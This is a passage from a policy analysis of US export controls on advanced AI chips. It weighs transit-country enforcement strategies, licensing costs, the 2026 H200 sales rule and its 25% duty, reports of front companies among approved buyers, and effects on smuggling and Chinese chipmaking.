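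Malaysia would struggle to copy it. Its 117 projects belong to many owners, and it can't offer to pay for data centres in America on the same scale. Malaysia could still negotiate a national allowance and give shares only to companies that accept inspections. That would make the government responsible for every recipient, giving it a strong reason to choose carefully but also an opportunity to favour well-connected firms.

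### Comparing the strategies

| Strategy | What it costs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing US rules | Staff time, Chinese retaliation, and the political cost of policing another country's law | Goodwill in Washington, but no promised supply |
| Passing its own controls | New law, inspectors, and delays for honest exporters | Offences that local prosecutors can charge, and its own records of where chips are |
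| Bargaining for assured access | Investment, security conditions, and dependence on the current US administration | A known number of chips |

Helping to enforce US rules is the quickest option, since a government can share customs records and let American inspectors in without passing a law. But its courts may not treat a breach of US rules as an offence, and Washington changes those rules often. If Malaysia had helped enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, it would have had to stop after four months.

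A government that passes its own controls can choose a rule defensible to both the United States and China. Malaysia could require a permit to export any server above a certain computing power, whatever the destination and whoever made the chips. Beijing would still see the purpose, but the rule wouldn't name China or depend on American law.

Malaysia could also enforce such a rule with a small staff. Six inspectors, each making about 90 visits a year, could check all 117 projects four times a year. The electricity supplier can also see whether a data centre is drawing as much power as its servers should need, which BIS's few officials abroad can't check themselves.

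Bargaining yields the most chips, but what a government can offer depends largely on the other two strategies. A country with inspection records and a few convictions can show that it deserves easier licensing. Singapore's request for "trusted access" would be stronger with a conviction in the server case. Most transit countries, unlike the Gulf states, can't offer money in place of such a record.

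### Whether country-wide licences are fair

The main complaint against licensing by country is that it punishes companies that have done nothing wrong. A Malaysian hospital group now has to go through the same licensing process as a smuggler's front company. Licensing also delays sales for suppliers elsewhere. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders for Southeast Asia until it gets licences, and the region accounts for 20–25% of its server business, according to 商傳媒.

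Suppose 100 Malaysian companies each order 100 eight-chip H100 servers, and three of the companies are fronts. If every order waits six months for a licence, the 97 honest companies postpone about $680 million in rental revenue, at $2 per chip per hour. That is about eight times the value of the servers the three fronts would have diverted, which are worth about $84 million.

BIS can't tell which three companies are the fronts, and the price of the hardware understates the harm, because the 300 diverted servers would contain 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Under a licence requirement, an honest company should still get its servers eventually. A requirement that hurts the whole country also gives its government a stronger reason to pursue smugglers. Malaysia announced its review of chip shipments within three days of the rule, after more than a year in which the permit seems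 to have achieved little.

This answer is persuasive for a temporary measure but much less so for a permanent one. Pressure on a government works only if the government can see how to end it. If Malaysia inspects every data centre and its companies still wait six months, it has little reason to keep paying for inspectors. Smugglers can also move to countries that aren't on the list, such as Japan. The Keelung defendants allegedly set up a company there and sent eight servers through it.

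BIS could address most of the complaint by issuing licences faster to companies with a clean record in local inspections. If those companies waited one month instead of six, the honest firms in the example would postpone about $113 million in revenue rather than $680 million. The front companies would still face the full review, because they would have no running data centre for a Malaysian inspector to visit.

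## Whether enforcement and chip sales policy serve the same aims

BIS now makes Malaysian companies apply for licences so that fewer chips reach China, but it has also licensed Nvidia to sell chips to China directly. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 combined.

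Enforcement and chip sales policy can be consistent if the government mainly wants to choose which chips China gets and who receives them. They conflict if the government wants to limit China's total computing power, because a chip adds the same amount whether or not its sale was licensed.

### Four aims

BIS wants to keep advanced chips from helping China's military and to preserve the American lead in AI. President Trump added revenue as an aim in December 2025, when he announced that the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. In November 2026, BIS added the aim of getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

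If Alibaba bought 10,000 H200s for its Chinese data centres at an assumed price of $25,000 each, the sale would be worth $250 million. The US government would receive $62.5 million of that, and Alibaba's engineers would keep using American hardware and software. But Alibaba would also get enough chips for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3, and American officials couldn't easily tell whether any of the chips were used for military work. The sale would raise revenue and spread American technology, but it would work against the aims of limiting China's AI computing power and keeping American chips out of military use.

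If Beijing let in all the chips that are waiting, the effect on the American lead would be large. According to Epoch AI, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including diverted chips. Another 600,000 would increase that total by almost a third.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump said on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that set out the details, took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

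Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can run a model, because the chip must read the model's weights again for each piece of an answer. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, and BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that figure. The B200 exceeds both the TPP and bandwidth limits.

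Meeting the limits only gets an application considered. The exporter also has to certify that:

- the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- its exports of that model to China and Macau, measured in TPP, won't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States
- the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no blacklisted party will have remote access to them
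- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment

The exporter must also describe how the recipient screens its customers and secures its building, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places.

The 50% cap is fairly loose for an older chip because it is based on all American sales since the model's launch. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to the mainland and Hong Kong combined, it should have shipped at least 1.2 million to American users.

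Another condition could affect China's open models. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Publishing weights transfers them to everybody, so on a strict reading, a startup that trained a model on rented H200s couldn't release its weights without BIS's agreement. Chinese developers release weights regularly, and it is hard to see how BIS would stop them.

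The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If ByteDance wanted to put the same H200s in a data centre it owned in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. This is odd for enforcement, because American officials can probably inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. For most purposes this is also the wrong thing to check, because an H200's performance is already public and the buyer's identity is harder to establish. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but the rule doesn't require an independent investigation of the customer comparable to the laboratory's test of the chip.

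### How the government takes its share

The government collects its 25% as an import duty, which Trump imposed in a proclamation on 14 January 2026. The White House justified it as a response to a national security threat. The duty applies to certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. Importers can usually reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation doesn't allow this.

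An H200 made in Taiwan travels to the United States, where Nvidia pays the duty and the laboratory tests its sample, and then goes to China. The legal reason for this detour is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging for licence applications. An import duty arguably avoids both problems, although a court might decide that a duty on goods bound for China is an export tax in practice.

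At the assumed price of $25,000, the duty is $6,250 per chip. On 600,000 chips it would come to $3.75 billion, more than eight times the budget BIS requested for 2027. The government collects the money when chips enter the United States, so it keeps the duty even if Beijing never lets them leave Hong Kong. That gives Washington a financial reason to approve sales regardless of how the chips are used afterwards.

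### What Nvidia has delivered

For months after the rule took effect, Nvidia had licences but had delivered no chips. By May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that each company could buy up to 75,000 chips, which would total about 750,000 across all of them.

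On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the quantity of H200s shipped to China was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. This fits Grunewald's estimate that about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland.

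The reported stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with other figures. Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips would have had to arrive within about 16 weeks. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia may still own many of the chips and not have counted them as sales. Or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the number may have been wrong.

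Nvidia doesn't seem to expect to sell data-centre computing products to China soon. Its revenue forecast of $130 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 includes no such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### The empty office in Beijing

BIS has approved at least two companies that reporters could not find at their listed addresses. It allowed one of them, New Matrix, to assemble H200s into servers. The company's registered address on the edge of Beijing was a hollow grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should be, according to Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their report for *The New York Times*. The building's directory didn't list the company, which was 17 months old.

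The ownership records are more worrying than the empty office, which could have an innocent explanation, such as a delayed move. The records link two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses tied to Wise Road, a private equity firm in China that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not reply to the reporters, and no government agency has made a finding against it.

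The newspaper had reported in September that Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Other approved companies reportedly have ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military. BIS has now cleared about two dozen firms. Its spokesman said it carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

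New Matrix would probably have failed the checks that BIS recommends to private companies, because it has little online presence and reporters couldn't find it at its address. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes that the number of chips New Matrix may handle hasn't been reported, so the harm could be small. But if a licensed assembler turned out to be a front, it would have legally obtained the kind of chips that smugglers in the Houston case had to mislabel.

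### Beijing's limits

Chinese officials have restricted H200 imports more effectively than BIS has. *The Information*, cited by AsiaOne, reported in July that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. For running models, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips first. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Briefly's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* summarised an earlier report of conditional approvals for more than 400,000. Deliveries have stayed far below either number.

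Beijing's approach makes sense if it wants to protect its own chipmakers without holding back its AI developers. Developers get some American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals supply the chips for answering users' questions, which is a larger and steadier business.

Washington allows each company up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of them must reportedly stay outside mainland China, which in practice means Hong Kong. But Hong Kong reportedly can't supply enough power for the licensed chips. 600,000 H200s can draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment.

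### Who wants what

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix. Scott was speaking about smuggling and remote access, so it isn't clear whether he would also end licensed H200 sales. Elizabeth Warren does object to Nvidia's legal sales. A group of Democratic senators had argued in January that H200s could help China's military, hackers and manufacturers, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Congress was also moving in December to ban Blackwell sales to China by law, but the ban would not cover the H200.

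Among AI companies, Anthropic has argued most prominently for denying China advanced chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that export controls could decide whether China matches the United States in powerful AI. At Davos a year later, he compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic has a commercial interest in denial because it competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of chips itself, but its argument could still be right. Chinese developers have themselves complained that they can't get enough chips.

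The case for denying China advanced chips was probably strongest in 2022. The Wire China (2025) reports that American officials wanted to act before Chinese companies acquired H100s and while China's ability to make chips was still limited. Chinese companies now have many H100s, so denying them H200s only slows further growth. Slowing it still matters, because 600,000 chips would be a big addition.

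Nvidia says that selling H200s to vetted commercial customers "strikes a thoughtful balance". The administration has also argued that selling older chips keeps China dependent. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The best evidence for this argument is Chinese developers' reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A company that has written years of code for CUDA has to rewrite much of it to switch to Huawei. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes a commentator named Dawani, who estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the chips training models in Chinese data centres still relied on CUDA.

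But Nvidia's other main argument undermines this one. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, says it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. If that is true because Washington could cut off supplies, Beijing has the same reason to keep its whole AI industry from depending on American technology. Beijing's import limits suggest that it shares this concern.

Nvidia's case for needing Chinese revenue is also weaker than it was. In 2025 it said the restrictions on its H20 chip would cost it $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025), which is about 5% of the $115.8 billion it earned in the quarter ending in October 2026. In the quarter before that, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

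Supporters of location verification say that if Washington allows a sale, the chips should have to report their location, which is compatible with either policy. This would help against resale to other countries, but not if an approved company in China gives a military laboratory access to its chips. American officials would need to inspect the company to discover that, and inspections in China require Beijing's permission. Requiring verification is much more useful if BIS also refuses new chips to any company that officials can't inspect.

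### Whether licensed sales reduce smuggling

A buyer who can get an H200 with a warranty from an authorised seller has little reason to pay a smuggler more for one without, so licensed sales could make smuggling unprofitable. Some evidence supports this. Smuggling through Chinese vendors seems to have surged between April and July 2025, when Washington blocked the H20. But Blackwell chips were becoming available around the same time, which would also have increased smuggling.

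So far, prices have risen, contrary to the argument. According to AsiaOne, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $860,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices everywhere, and an asking price isn't a completed sale. In October, a Chinese university agreed to pay less, 437,350 yuan (about $62,000) for each H200 card, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight cards at that price would still cost about $500,000, before the rest of the server.

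This doesn't refute the argument, because few licensed chips have arrived. If Beijing let in all 600,000, H200 prices would probably fall sharply and smugglers would stop bothering with them. But that wouldn't help with three groups of customers:

- Companies on the Entity List can't get licences, so they would still need smugglers or an approved company willing to resell.
- Small companies may not get an allowance from BIS or import permission from Beijing.
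- Companies that want Blackwells can't legally buy them at any price.

The last group probably matters most. AsiaOne reported that sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If it holds eight B200s, the buyer pays about 47% more for the same TPP than with an H200 server, so some companies want the better chip, not just more computing power. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported in November that the equipment at a Chinese data centre included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that is one of Nvidia's most powerful products. No number of H200 licences would replace a machine like that, although a company with 100,000 licensed H200s would have less need to buy smuggled chips of any kind.

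The government's share weakens the argument even for the H200. If Nvidia passes the duty on, a licensed buyer pays $31,250 for a $25,000 chip. A smuggler doesn't pay the duty, so he can undercut the legal price as long as his costs and profit total less than $6,250. That is 25% of the chip's price, close to the 30% at the low end of intermediaries' markups in 2025. Without the duty, he couldn't undercut the legal price at a profit, because his chip costs more to deliver. The smuggled chip still has no warranty, which would put off some buyers.

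Licensing also gives smugglers some cover, because an H200 in mainland China is no longer suspicious in itself.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and they are partly right. Companies that use Huawei's chips give it money and bug reports, and they might never have put up with its less mature software if they could have bought Nvidia chips freely.

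Jensen Huang often makes this case using market share, which is poor evidence for it. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, and James wrote in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips had taken over the market. Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips in China and Huawei sells 200,000, so Huawei has 17% of the market. If Washington bans Nvidia's chips, Huawei's share rises to 100% even if it makes no more chips than before. The relevant evidence is whether Huawei makes more chips after the ban.

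Huawei's output of AI chips has grown, though the figures are uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Dawani similarly estimated that shipments of Nvidia's H20 were five times the projected shipments of Huawei's new Ascend chip. *Bloomberg* reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C is about 80% as fast as an H100, so those chips would have the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, less than that of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

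It isn't clear that the chip controls caused this one-year doubling. Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. It also kept restricting Nvidia's chips after Washington allowed them, so relaxing the controls hasn't removed Beijing's reason to build its own chips.

The argument depends mostly on what limits Chinese production. If Chinese chipmakers have spare capacity and lack customers, selling H200s takes business from them and slows them down. If they already sell everything they can make, H200s add to China's total chip supply, and Chinese chipmakers are held back instead by controls on manufacturing equipment, such as the machines Applied Materials shipped to SMIC.

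The second explanation fits the evidence better. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are a weaker product that needs no special permission from Washington, and the companies probably would not have ordered so many if Huawei could supply enough good chips. Rising H200 prices also suggest a shortage. Chinese production may catch up with demand in a few years, and selling older American chips would then do more to slow that production.

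### The American AI exports programme

The United States also promotes AI exports to friendlier countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for fields such as healthcare. The government supports the packages it chooses with diplomacy and financing, such as loans and guarantees. The companies still have to comply with export controls.

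The programme is a more direct way to spread American technology than selling H200s to a country that is trying to replace them. But the enforcement rules make some packages harder to deliver. A Malaysian-owned operator now needs a licence for every Blackwell it buys, while an American-owned one is exempt. The programme will therefore be easiest to use where foreign governments are content to rent from American cloud companies, but many governments want their own data centres.

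The H200 rule has a similar problem. It forbids sales to China that would delay American customers, but does not protect customers in Japan or India. If chips are scarce, Nvidia could fill a Chinese order while a buyer in an allied country waits. BIS could fix this by extending the certification to cover packages the government has chosen to support.

Frequent rule changes, such as the quick reversal of the Diffusion Rule, also make American suppliers less attractive to a government planning a data centre. Financing can make an American package cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer will be able to get the next generation of chips.

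The table gives the likely direction of each policy's effect.

| Policy | Keep the lead in AI | Deny military use | Spread American technology | Earn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against smugglers | Helps | Helps | Hurts a little, by delaying honest buyers | Little effect |
| Ban on Blackwell sales to China | Helps | Helps | Hurts in China | Hurts |
| Licensed H200 sales to China | Hurts if Beijing admits the chips | Hurts if approved buyers are fronts | Untested while Beijing limits imports | Helps |
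| 25% duty on those sales | Untested | Hurts if it keeps smuggling profitable | Hurts, by raising prices | Helps |
| Limits on remote access | Helps | Untested | Hurts | Hurts |
| Licences for five transit countries | Untested | Untested | Hurts | Hurts |
| Location verification | Untested | Untested | Untested | Little effect |
| American AI exports programme | Untested | Little effect | Untested | Untested |
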